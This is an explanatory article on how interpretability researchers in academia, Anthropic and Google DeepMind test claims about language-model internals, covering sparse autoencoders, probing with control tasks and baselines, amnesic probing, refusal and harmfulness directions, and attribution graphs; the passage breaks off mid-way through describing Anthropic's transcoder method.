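# Evidence standards in mechanistic interpretability at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and in academia

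## What interpretability researchers claim, and why the claims are hard to check

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that examines the computation inside a neural network to explain how the network turns inputs into outputs. Today it mainly studies large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers design the training procedure, but they do not choose what the model learns, and nobody can read the result like ordinary program code. Researchers with access to the model can record the numbers it computes and change them partway through, but they have difficulty saying what the numbers stand for and showing that their answer is right.

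Safety is a large part of the motive for interpretability research. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that two models can behave identically while one uses a robust method and the other uses a shortcut that fails in new situations. Behavioural tests may not distinguish the two until the shortcut fails. A correct account of the models' internal computation could, but research groups disagree about how to tell whether an account is correct.

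### The working parts

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token it carries a running list of numbers, and every layer adds something to the list:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the list after layer $\ell$, and the list at any one layer is called an activation. $a_\ell$ comes from the layer's attention component, which moves information between tokens, and $m_\ell$ comes from its multilayer perceptron, which processes each token's information separately. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a prediction of the next token. A neuron is a single unit inside a multilayer perceptron that produces one number.

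A feature is a property of the input or upcoming output that the network represents internally, for example that a sentence is in French or that the next line should end in a certain rhyme. Early researchers hoped to find one neuron for each feature, but many neurons turned out to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores many more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions share neurons. This is possible because a list of $d$ numbers has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to each other, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, since polysemantic neurons can also arise when there are enough neurons for every feature. The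 hypothesis was challenged again in 2026.

If superposition is right, the natural next step is to look for the directions, and researchers introduced sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to do that. An SAE is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite activations. Its encoder $E$ turns an activation $h$ into a much longer list $z = E(h)$, and its decoder $D$ turns $z$ back into an approximation of $h$. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible, on average over a large collection of activations:

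$$\lVert h - D(z) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. In the second term, $\lVert z \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values in $z$, and $\lambda$ is a positive number that sets the weight of this sum. The penalty pushes most entries of $z$ to zero, so each activation is rebuilt from only a few active entries. Penalizing the number of active entries would be more direct, but that number has no useful gradient for training. Researchers also hold each decoder direction at a fixed length. Otherwise training could shrink the entries of $z$ and lengthen the directions to compensate, which would lower the penalty without making $z$ sparser.

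Each entry of $z$ is a latent, with its own direction in the space of activations. Researchers label a latent by reading the texts on which it is most active, or have another language model do this. Anthropic's papers call latents "features", which can be confusing because researchers often dispute whether a latent corresponds to a feature of the network.

Probing starts with a property instead of a component. The researcher collects labelled examples with and without the property, then trains a small classifier to predict the label from activations. A linear probe computes only a weighted sum of the activations $h$, written $w \cdot h + b$, where $w$ is a list of learned weights and $b$ a learned constant, and predicts the label from whether the result is above or below zero. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the two approaches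 as finding roles for given components and finding components for given roles.

A circuit is a set of connected components, such as neurons, attention heads or latents, that together produce some behaviour. An intervention is a deliberate change to an activation during the computation, made to see how this affects the output. Researchers can delete a component's contribution (ablation), copy in an activation from a different prompt (patching), or add a chosen direction (a steering vector).

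### Five claims about harmful intent

Take the statement "this model represents harmful intent", about a chatbot that refuses dangerous requests. It could mean at least five things.

| Claim | What it says about harmful intent | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Readout | An observer can read it off the model's activations | A probe's accuracy on new prompts |
| Use | The model's output depends on that information | Interventions that add, remove or swap it |
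| Mechanism | A particular circuit turns the information into a refusal | Tests of whether the circuit is necessary and sufficient |
| Own units | Harmful intent is one of the units in which the model itself computes | Indirect measures only |
| Usefulness | The finding helps with a job, such as flagging dangerous requests | Comparison with other ways of doing the job |

Claims that a probe can read a property from a model's activations are harder to check than they sound, because the probe may be detecting something else. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate malicious from harmless prompts in seven models. The probes scored above 98 percent on held-out prompts from the same collections, but caught at most 31 percent of the harmful prompts in HarmBench, which was outside the training data (out-of-distribution). The researchers then rewrote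 malicious prompts to remove the harm but kept most of the wording, changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread", for example. The probes still flagged between 63 and 92 percent of the harmless versions as malicious. Rephrasing those versions brought accuracy back up to between 83 and 100 percent. The probes were largely detecting phrasing and trigger words, and a simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well on the original data.

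Probes do not always fail like this. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported linear probes that detected harmful intent almost perfectly, even in unfamiliar jailbreaks (prompts built to trick a model into complying). Their training data included harmless requests containing harmful text, such as a request to count the words in a harmful passage, which may have kept the probes from relying on vocabulary.

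Even when a probe detects the right property, it doesn't show that the model uses that information. The information may be left over from earlier processing, and later layers may never use it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal as an example in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. A correlation between activations and refusals shows that refusal can be decoded from a layer, but showing that the layer computes refusal requires an intervention.

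In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) averaged the activations at the last token of harmful instructions, subtracted the average for harmless ones, and called the difference a harmfulness direction. They took a refusal direction from the end of the whole prompt, after the formatting tokens that follow the user's words. Adding either direction to a harmless request could make a model refuse it, so measuring refusals could not distinguish the two. The team therefore appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to which the model should reply "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

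Researchers had often taken the refusal direction for a representation of harmfulness. Steering along it changed behaviour, but on this evidence the label was wrong. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) summarises the general problem as "present ≠ attributed ≠ perturbable ≠ causally used". A probe can find a variable, a scoring method can credit a component with an effect, and changing the activation can change the output, even if the model does not rely on that variable. A test has to be specific to the variable in question, as the appended question was. Even then, adding a direction shows how the model responds to that change, but not quite what it relies on when its activations are left alone.

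A claim about a mechanism is stronger still. Zhao and colleagues left the circuit between harmfulness and refusal to future work, including which components write the information, which later ones read it, and how this produces a refusal. A proposed circuit is necessary if removing it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if it can produce the behaviour with everything outside it disabled. In practice, small circuits seldom pass both tests. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 percent of a behaviour's variance, and models often have redundant pathways that take over when one fails. Even when a circuit passes an ablation test, a different set of components might pass it too.

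Even if the circuit were complete, its parts would come from a decomposition that the researchers chose. An accountant can split a company's spending by department or by month, and both breakdowns add up to the same total. Similarly, a model might have separate units for fraud, weapons and malware, but none for "harmful intent" in general. In the steering work, harmfulness directions varied between categories of risk, which hints at this. Smith and colleagues found that no single SAE latent matched their linear probe, and that classifiers needed about 20 latents just to fit the training data. Their results are consistent with either of two explanations. The model may have no basic concept of harmful intent, in which case the probe captured a mixture of many other concepts, or it may have one that the SAE failed to learn.

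A finding can be useful before these questions are settled. Zhao and colleagues turned their harmfulness clusters into a detector. On one model, it correctly classified 75 percent of jailbreaks that relied on persuasion, against 17.8 percent for Llama Guard 3, a model trained for such filtering. The detector would be just as accurate even if harmfulness were a blend of a dozen other concepts. Conversely, researchers can identify a mechanism correctly and still be unable to control the behaviour reliably.

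### The missing answer key

An image classifier is easy to mark: someone has labelled the photographs, and the network's answers match the labels or they don't. An SAE has no such labels to match. To mark one properly, a researcher would need to know that activations really arise as

$$h = D^{*} z^{*} + \epsilon$$

where $D^{*}$ is the true set of feature directions, $z^{*}$ says how strongly each feature is present, and $\epsilon$ is a small remainder. Then the question would be whether the SAE had recovered $D^{*}$, give or take the order and scale of its entries. For language models nobody knows $D^{*}$. Smith and colleagues doubt that a set of "true concepts" exists at all, and Anthropic's researchers are hardly more definite: Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, call their own notion of a feature "fuzzy".

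Dictionary learning methods such as sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can provably recover a model's true directions if those directions are close enough to perpendicular, but Barez and colleagues think language models probably violate this condition. When two SAEs are trained on the same data from different random starting points, often fewer than half of their latents match, although broader clusters of meaning are more stable. It therefore seems unlikely that both dictionaries contain the features the model itself uses.

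So researchers rely on indirect measures, most commonly reconstruction error. Many different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations about equally well, so this measure does little to distinguish between them. A low average error can also hide the loss of information someone needs. When the Google DeepMind team trained linear probes on an SAE's reconstructed activations instead of the originals, the probes became significantly worse at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* likewise warns that reconstruction error may be a poor proxy for performance on the tasks people care about.

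Readable labels are the other common measure. A language model writes a description of a latent, and researchers check whether the description predicts when the latent is active on new text. As Joshi and colleagues point out, a good score shows that the description separates texts that activate the latent from texts that do not. It does not confirm what the latent does in the computation. A network's concepts also might not have names in a human language, so a label may reflect the reader's categories more than the model's. Researchers would like to measure faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the network computes, but they can only do so indirectly because they have no known correct explanation to compare against.

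### Three research settings

Academic researchers, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have responded by testing claims in different ways. Academic language researchers, who did much of the early work with probes, ask for controls, such as a probe trained on random labels, and for baselines, which are simpler methods that a result must beat. Anthropic's interpretability team studies single behaviours in detail. It maps them as attribution graphs inside a more readable approximation of the model, then tests the map by intervening on the original model. Google DeepMind's team asks whether a method beats simple alternatives on a task that can be described without mentioning interpretability.

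These are tendencies, and people and arguments often cross between them. Sharkey and colleagues include staff from both companies and several universities. Max Tegmark of MIT and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind co-wrote *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which tested SAEs against strong baselines. Callum McDougall is credited on both Anthropic's case studies of March 2025 and the Google DeepMind report of the same month that found SAEs inadequate.

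## Academic probing: no result without a control and a baseline

In the late 2010s, many researchers in natural language processing, the field that studies how computers handle human language, used probes to find out what language models had learned about grammar. The models had trained on plain text without grammatical labels, yet probes could often predict a word's part of speech (noun, verb, adjective and so on) from the activations with well over 90 percent accuracy. That accuracy alone did not show that the models had discovered parts of speech on their own.

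But a probe is itself a learning system, and its training data contain the right answers. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a 2019 blog post, compares probing to training a classifier to recognise objects in a camera's pictures. The classifier's success wouldn't show that the camera had learned to recognise objects. Similarly, if a model's activations preserve the whole sentence, a powerful enough probe can learn from them anything it could have learned from the sentence itself, so its accuracy is weak evidence about the model. This worry led academics to demand controls and baselines.

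### Random labels as a control

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to assign one of 45 part-of-speech tags to each word in a standard collection of English sentences. Then they made a second version of the task, which they called a control task, in which the tags meant nothing. For each distinct word in the vocabulary, they drew one of the 45 tags at random, with common tags more likely to come up, and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word. If "run" drew the adjective tag, it counted as an adjective in both "a long run" and "they run".

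ELMo cannot have learned the random tags, because they have no connection to language and did not exist during its training. A probe can still learn them, because activations usually contain enough information to identify the current word, and the probe can memorise each word's tag. Most words in the test sentences also occur in the probe's training sentences, so a probe that memorises well will also score well on the test sentences. It has to guess only when a word did not occur in its training sentences.

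Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as the difference between its two scores:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

They compared linear probes with small neural networks that have one or two hidden layers between the activation and the answer. These are the results for ELMo's first layer, in percent:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
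|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probes beat the linear one by only a tenth of a point on the real tags but by more than 20 points on the random tags, so their small advantage on the real tags may well come from memorising. Even the linear probe memorised a good deal. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 reduced memorisation with almost no loss of accuracy, whereas dropout, the most popular way of restraining a probe at the time, did not reliably help.

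The problem was worse in a harder task, where the probe had to find which word each word in a sentence depends on grammatically. For the control, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3 percent on the real task and slightly higher, 93.0 percent, on the control. But after tuning for selectivity, the probe with two hidden layers scored 92.8 percent on the real task, against 91.0 for the simplest probe. Simple probes may be unable to extract some of ELMo's information about sentence structure, and Hewitt and Liang accept that researchers will sometimes want a larger probe for this reason.

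A more accurate probe can be less informative about a network, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a network's activations mark whether a word is a noun, but contain no general signal that separates verbs from adjectives. The test set has 50 nouns, 25 verbs and 25 adjectives. A small probe reads the noun signal and labels everything else a verb, so it gets 75 of the 100 words right. On a control task that assigns each word one of three equally common random labels, it gets only about 33 right because it cannot tell individual words apart. Its selectivity is therefore about 42 points. A large probe also uses faint traces of each word's identity to memorise the verbs and adjectives in its training data. It gets 95 words right on the real task and 90 on the control, for a selectivity of 5 points. Someone who looked only at accuracy would prefer the large probe and wrongly conclude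 that the network separates verbs from adjectives. The small probe is a better guide to the network because its mistakes are all adjectives labelled as verbs, a distinction the network doesn't make.

Hewitt and Liang found a real case that may be similar. Several earlier studies had found that probes predicted parts of speech better from ELMo's first layer than from its second, which suggested that the first layer represented them better. In their experiments, the linear probe was again slightly more accurate on the first layer, with 97.2 percent against 96.6. But its selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 against 26.0. The first layer is closer to the input, and individual words may be easier to recognise there, which would help a probe that relies on memorised words. According to the blog post, the result is consistent with this explanation but does not confirm it, and "merely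 reopens the question" of which layer represents parts of speech better.

Selectivity also measures only how much a probe relies on memorising words. Belinkov's survey of probing and its critics, *Probing Classifiers* (2022), points out that it is less clear how to build a control task for a property of a whole sentence, such as its tense. A control task for words gives each word the same random label in training and test, but whole sentences rarely appear in both.

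### Baselines and the size of the probe

A probe's score means little without a baseline, which Belinkov illustrates by asking what a researcher should make of a score of 87.8. The simplest baseline is the score from always giving the most common answer. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe to recognise names of people, places and similar entities in the activations of BERT, a Google language model from 2018. The probe was right 93.5 percent of the time, but always giving the most common label would have scored 86.1 percent, since most words are not names.

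A more demanding baseline is a randomised version of the model, which has learned nothing. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on its activations and measures how much better the probe does on the real model. Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman found in 2018 that part-of-speech probes did nearly as well on untrained layers as on trained ones. The gap became clear only when they gave the probes much less training data. Random layers scramble their input without destroying it, so a probe with plenty of examples can still recover the words and memorise their tags.

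Hewitt and Liang also ran this comparison, passing ELMo's representations of single words through an untrained network in place of the layers that combine words into sentences. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.1 percent on the untrained version and 97.0 percent on ELMo's second layer. By that baseline, the second layer had learned nothing about parts of speech. But the probe's selectivity was 1.6 on the untrained version and 8.8 on the trained layer, and the linear probe showed a larger gap in the same direction. Probes on the trained layer seem to have reached the same accuracy while relying less on memorised words. A baseline without a control would have led to the wrong conclusion here, which is a good reason to ask for both.

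Other researchers tried to build the probe's effort into the score. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov did this in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). Suppose Alice and Bob both have a model's activations but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label $y$ a probability $p(y \mid h)$ from the activation $h$, sending that label costs

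$$-\log_2 p(y \mid h)$$

bits. A label with probability one half costs one bit, and a label with probability one sixteenth costs four. Bob also needs the probe, and this is where the effort comes in. One solution is to send the labels in batches. Alice sends the first batch without any help, both of them train the same probe on it, and they use that probe to encode the next batch. A probe that needs thousands of examples before it predicts well will run up a large bill on the way, even if its final accuracy is excellent. The total number of bits therefore reflects how easily a property can be extracted as well as how accurately.

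Tiago Pimentel and colleagues disputed the objection to large probes in 2020, arguing that the most powerful probe available gives the best estimate of how much information the activations contain. This is correct for information in the technical sense. But activations cannot contain more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence itself, so a measure of total information cannot show whether the network has made the grammar easier to extract. Pimentel and colleagues pointed this out themselves and proposed measuring ease of extraction instead. They later recommended reporting the trade-off between accuracy and complexity over a range of probes.

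A researcher who tests $n$ sets of activations for $m$ properties, using $z$ kinds of probe with $k$ settings each, has to train $n \times m \times z \times k$ probes. For twelve layers, three properties, two kinds of probe and fifty settings, that is 3,600 probes, not counting controls. *Does My Representation Capture X?* (Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues, 2021) introduced Probe-Ably, software that runs such sweeps, generates control tasks and plots selectivity against probe complexity. It advises users to distrust rising accuracy when selectivity starts to fall.

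However, if the user supplies no control task, Probe-Ably assigns a random label to each individual example. Hewitt and Liang gave each word a fixed random label, so that a probe that memorised the labels would also score well on new sentences. When every example gets its own random label, no probe of any size can beat chance on new examples, so selectivity measured on them does not penalise memorising. Ferreira and colleagues used Hewitt and Liang's version in their own demonstration, but a user who accepts the default could report a high selectivity score even for a probe that memorises.

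### Properties that the network does not need

A probe can pass these tests because the network really does encode a property, such as the tense of a sentence. Many researchers took such findings as evidence that the network needed the property for its task. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) tested this inference by training networks on data in which the property did not help with the task.

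Their task was natural language inference, in which a network reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. From a standard collection of nearly 400,000 sentence pairs, they picked out about 70,000 in which the main verbs of both sentences were in the past tense. Because tense never varies in these pairs, it cannot help a network choose between answers. They trained one set of networks on these pairs and another on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs, then trained probes to tell past from present tense. They did the same for singular and plural subjects and objects.

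The restriction made almost no difference to the probes' accuracy. In a typical comparison, the tense probe was right 82.9 percent of the time for a network trained on ordinary pairs and 82.8 percent for one trained only on the past tense. Guessing would give 50 percent. The probes could not have relied on memorised words, because the key words in the test sentences did not appear in the training sentences.

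Much of the information about tense came from the word vectors the networks started with, which are lists of numbers from an earlier system that had already learned a lot about how words behave. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, the tense probe's accuracy for the same type of network fell from 82.5 to 61.4 percent. So a researcher who credited the inference task with teaching the network about tense would mostly have been measuring the effect of the word vectors. But even with random vectors, the probe detected tense above chance, and about equally well whether or not the training data varied in tense.

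This experiment probably included some present-tense sentences by mistake, because Ravichander and colleagues sorted the sentences automatically, with a method that agreed with existing tense labels only 89 percent of the time. Their second experiment avoids the problem by using artificial data. A network read two strings made of the letters a, b and c, and had to decide whether they began with the same letter. In a random half of the strings, the researchers inserted a "c" after the first letter, where it had no effect on the answer. The network solved the task perfectly, and a classifier reading its internal representation could still tell with 90 percent accuracy whether a string contained a "c". This information remained easy to recover even when they trained the network to hide it. Smaller networks tended to retain less of it, which suggests that networks keep useless information partly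 because they have room for it.

### Removing a property and measuring again

According to Belinkov, a main limitation of probing is that it can show that a network encodes information but not that the network uses it. Researchers train the probe separately from the network, so its success doesn't depend on what the network does with the information. Controls and baselines can't remove this limitation, since they only make it more certain that the information is there.

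Elazar and colleagues proposed to remove the information and see whether the network gets worse at its task. They call the method amnesic probing. It starts with an ordinary linear probe, which reads a property from an activation $h$ along a direction $w$. Subtracting the part of $h$ that lies along $w$ gives

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

Now $w \cdot \tilde{h} = 0$, so the probe gives the same output for every input. A new probe may still detect the property along another direction, so the researchers train one, remove its direction too, and repeat until a new probe is barely more accurate than always guessing the most common label. Then they pass the altered activations through the rest of the network.

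Removing a property from the activations needs its own controls, because any damage to them might hurt performance. Elazar and colleagues therefore also removed an equal number of random directions. If that hurt performance as much, they concluded that they had no evidence that the network used the property. To check whether they had also removed other information correlated with the property, they gave the network the property's correct labels as an extra input, retrained the last step, and looked at whether performance recovered.

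They applied the method to BERT's final layer, just before it predicts a word. With intact activations BERT predicted about 94 percent of words correctly, an easy task in this version because the word itself was part of the input. All figures except the number of directions are percentages:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words predicted after removal | Words predicted after random removal |
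|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine categories | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, broad categories | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

In the rows for phrases, probes could read phrase boundaries from the activations with well over 80 percent accuracy, compared with below 60 percent for always giving the more common answer. Yet BERT predicted words slightly better after this information was removed. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had no detectable relationship with the damage done by removal, although six is few for such a comparison.

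The evidence that BERT uses broad parts of speech is fairly good. Removing them hurt performance far more than removing random directions, and giving the labels back restored it. The errors were also what you would expect if BERT had lost this information. When the researchers hid words and had BERT infer them from context, removing part of speech cut its accuracy on determiners such as "the" and "a" from 82 to 17 percent, but on nouns only from 43 to 34 percent. In sentences they inspected, BERT's prediction changed from "and" to "rotate" and from "of" to "say".

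The evidence that BERT uses grammatical dependencies is much weaker. A BERT activation has 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30, and removing 738 random directions did almost as much damage. With hidden words, BERT's accuracy was 4.7 percent after either kind of removal. By the researchers' own rule, that result is no evidence that BERT uses the dependencies. They also decline to rank the properties by importance, because the number of directions removed varies so much from one property to another.

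A network may still use a property even if erasing it has no effect. The method removes only what a linear probe can find, and when Elazar and colleagues erased parts of speech from one of BERT's early layers, probes could often recover them from later layers. Barez and colleagues note that a network may also keep a second copy of the information or reach the same answer by another route. The phrase-boundary result applies only to the last layer. BERT may well have used phrase boundaries earlier, since removing them from some middle layers reduced its accuracy at predicting hidden words.

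Belinkov contrasts these results with a 2018 study by Mario Giulianelli and colleagues. They used a probe for singular and plural to adjust a language model's activations, and the model got better at making verbs agree with their subjects. Networks use some of the information that probes find but not all of it, and a probe's accuracy alone does not show which information is used.

### From probes to mechanistic interpretability

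These lessons are now part of the advice for the wider field. In a survey, Barez and colleagues, including Elazar, ask anyone who publishes a probing result to report control tasks, use the simplest probe that will do, test whether the information is causally relevant by removing or patching it, and repeat the work with different random seeds and data splits. Researchers have also applied the same standards to newer methods. They have trained SAEs on random networks, devised formal hypothesis tests for circuits, urged colleagues to disclose their causal assumptions, and compared SAE-based probes with ordinary linear ones.

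Two position papers from 2026 address what would make interpretability as a whole trustworthy. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes three requirements. A claim should be falsifiable, meaning that a specific test could prove it wrong. It should be reproducible, so that the method finds the same mechanism in repeated runs and on somewhat different data. And it should be predictive, so that researchers can tell in advance which new inputs will cause trouble.

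Their running example is a system that translates "the doctor" into Spanish with a masculine article. Suppose every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor, and researchers find a neuron that causes the masculine article. The neuron might respond to doctors, in which case the system is biased, or to men, in which case it may be translating correctly. Interventions on the same data cannot show which, because both explanations fit the results equally well. The researchers need sentences about doctors who are not men, or men who are not doctors, for which the two explanations make different predictions. Hewitt and Liang had much the same problem with parts of speech and memorised words.

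Lee and colleagues grade four families of methods against the three requirements:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention patterns | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Concept bottleneck models are networks that must base their answers on concepts chosen by experts, such as visible signs of arthritis in an X-ray. Explanations from attention patterns rely on which words the model draws information from. No family meets all three requirements, and probing is the only one without a "no". The grades are the judgement of a position paper with no new experiments, so they are best read as a summary of where its authors see gaps. The "no" for SAE reproducibility has the most direct support. Lee and colleagues cite differences between training runs,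 and a case in which an SAE latent for refusal, found in chat-formatted text, failed to carry over to ordinary web text.

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, focus more on what happens after publication. They begin with a dispute over how small networks learn group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. Two peer-reviewed studies gave contradictory explanations, and a third later showed that both were partly right and that their methods had made them impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues believe that much of the knowledge needed to catch such problems exists only in forum threads, chat servers and private messages. Failed replications and small corrections rarely become papers, and researchers get little credit for them.

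They propose a public platform where people can post such results at any time, attach them to the claims they affect, and build a record as reviewers. Recurring lessons would become guidelines that anyone can challenge with evidence. The platform would also track which assumptions each claim depends on and warn the claim's followers if one of them failed. Several of the sample guidelines come from the debate about probes. Researchers should run their method on random models or scrambled labels to check that the results get worse, and they should follow up a successful probe with an intervention.

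Lan and colleagues discuss the objection that practical success, such as steering a model, may make it unnecessary to audit the explanation. They reply that someone still has to define success, and that a benchmark may leave out cases that matter in use. Others may fear that fixed standards would stifle a young field, so Lan and colleagues keep the guidelines minimal and open to revision, and warn against treating them as a checklist that certifies a study. The larger difficulty is that the platform depends on active users and, as they acknowledge, has none yet. They also say that the kind of work it requires currently brings researchers little reward.

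The agreement among these documents is also narrower than it looks. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford co-wrote both position papers and the survey, and most of the audit proposal's authors list an affiliation with the company Martian. The documents show that the demands have influential advocates, but not that most researchers follow them.

### Someone has to name the property first

The academic standard works best when there is a definite claim to test. Researchers can use it to detect when a probe has memorised its answers, when a property was already in the word vectors, or when the network carries information it doesn't use. These tests require a chosen property and a set of labelled examples. Amnesic probing requires them too, because it removes whatever a probe for that property can find.

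Belinkov lists the need to choose a property in advance among the basic limitations of probing. Researchers tend to study properties for which labelled data exist, often in English, and to choose those they already expect to matter, which can bias their conclusions. He mentions an isolated attempt to loosen this restriction, in which Julian Michael, Jan Botha and Ian Tenney used a probe to sort activations into clusters that were not defined in advance. Some clusters matched familiar categories such as personhood, and others were new. The researchers still had to start with a property for the clusters to help predict. Belinkov also found few cases in which probing had led to a better model.

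Barez and colleagues recommend using probes mainly to generate hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses by intervention. Probes can narrow down a list of candidates, such as which of twenty known properties a layer encodes, but they help less when the network does something nobody has thought of. For example, a researcher would have to suspect that a model plans its rhymes before training a probe to detect the rhyme planned for the end of a line.

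## Anthropic: case studies tested by intervention

In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues on Anthropic's interpretability team found a rhyme plan of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's small commercial models. They were studying how the model finishes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Internal units for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before the model began the second line, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected the model to improvise that line word by word and settle on a rhyme only at the end.

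The team treats discoveries like this as its main results and argues that they deserve as much trust as a well-controlled measurement.

### The case for qualitative evidence

In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, a 2024 essay, team members Olah and Jermyn point out that young sciences often describe things long before they can measure them usefully. The discovery of cells, for example, was a qualitative result that took many decades to lead to anything like a white blood cell count.

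A mature science can rely on single numbers because it already knows which explanations are plausible. Physicists can design a gravitational-wave experiment to decide between general relativity and one named rival by measuring a quantity for which the two theories predict different values. Interpretability researchers don't have such a list of explanations, and they still argue about whether it makes sense to describe a model in terms of features at all. Olah and Jermyn compare this position to that of a 19th-century physicist trying to explain how the Sun produces its energy, who would have missed nuclear physics however carefully they tested the explanations they had.

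Olah and Jermyn's second argument is that any summary number leaves out most of the data, so a researcher has to know what the number tracks. Anscombe's quartet, for example, is a set of four small datasets that have the same means, standard deviations and correlation but look completely different when plotted. Olah and Jermyn criticize papers that define a metric, claim that it corresponds to some interesting property, and then measure it very carefully, with error bars. They call this cargo-cult science because the researchers take care in measuring the metric but not in checking whether it tracks the property.

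Hewitt and Liang had the same worry about probe accuracy and responded with a better control. Olah and Jermyn recommend that researchers spend more time examining data in detail, and that they be suspicious of metrics until that work has shown what the metrics mean.

They give an example from their own team, which replaced the usual sparsity penalty for autoencoders with one based on the hyperbolic tangent, or tanh. This function climbs from 0 and levels off at 1, so a very active latent is penalised hardly more than a fairly active one, which brings the penalty closer to a count of the active latents. The summary statistics looked promising, and the researchers realised they were misleading only when they later inspected the latents. The team still used a tanh penalty in the training recipe for its March 2025 models.

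To tell whether a qualitative result is real, Olah and Jermyn look for what they call the signal of structure, a pattern so detailed that neither chance nor the measuring instrument could have produced it. Such a pattern must come from the object under study, even if nobody understands it yet. Robert Hooke needed no error bars when he drew cells under his microscope in the 17th century, because a lens can add flare or distortion but can't add rows of small chambers. It also wouldn't matter if Hooke had looked at hundreds of dull specimens first and never mentioned them. Olah and Jermyn think of the signal of structure as an informal relative of statistical significance, for patterns that nobody predicted.

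The argument depends on ruling out every other source of the pattern. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to an image classifier, can look impressively structured, mostly because the picture itself is structured. Olah and Jermyn raise this example themselves and warn that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with qualitative research. The saliency map problem is one reason other researchers have run interpretability methods on networks with random weights.

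A clear signal of structure shows that the structure exists, but doesn't settle what it means. One of Olah and Jermyn's examples is the pattern of connections between curve-detecting neurons in an image network, and they grant that people could argue over how to interpret it. The claim that a model plans its rhymes is also an interpretation. To support such claims, the team wants a second type of evidence, which it gets by changing the model's activations.

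### From a prompt to an attribution graph

Lindsey and colleagues explain their method with a simpler prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Austin". The model could reach the same answer by working it out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or by recalling an ending memorised from a similar sentence in its training data.

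Because so many neurons are polysemantic, the team built a replacement model, in which more readable units do the work of Haiku's multilayer perceptrons. The units belong to a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that receives a perceptron's input and predicts its output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on methods, define it by two equations, which in the notation used so far are

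$$u_\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(E_\ell\, x_\ell), \qquad \hat{m}_\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} D_{k \to \ell}\, u_k$$

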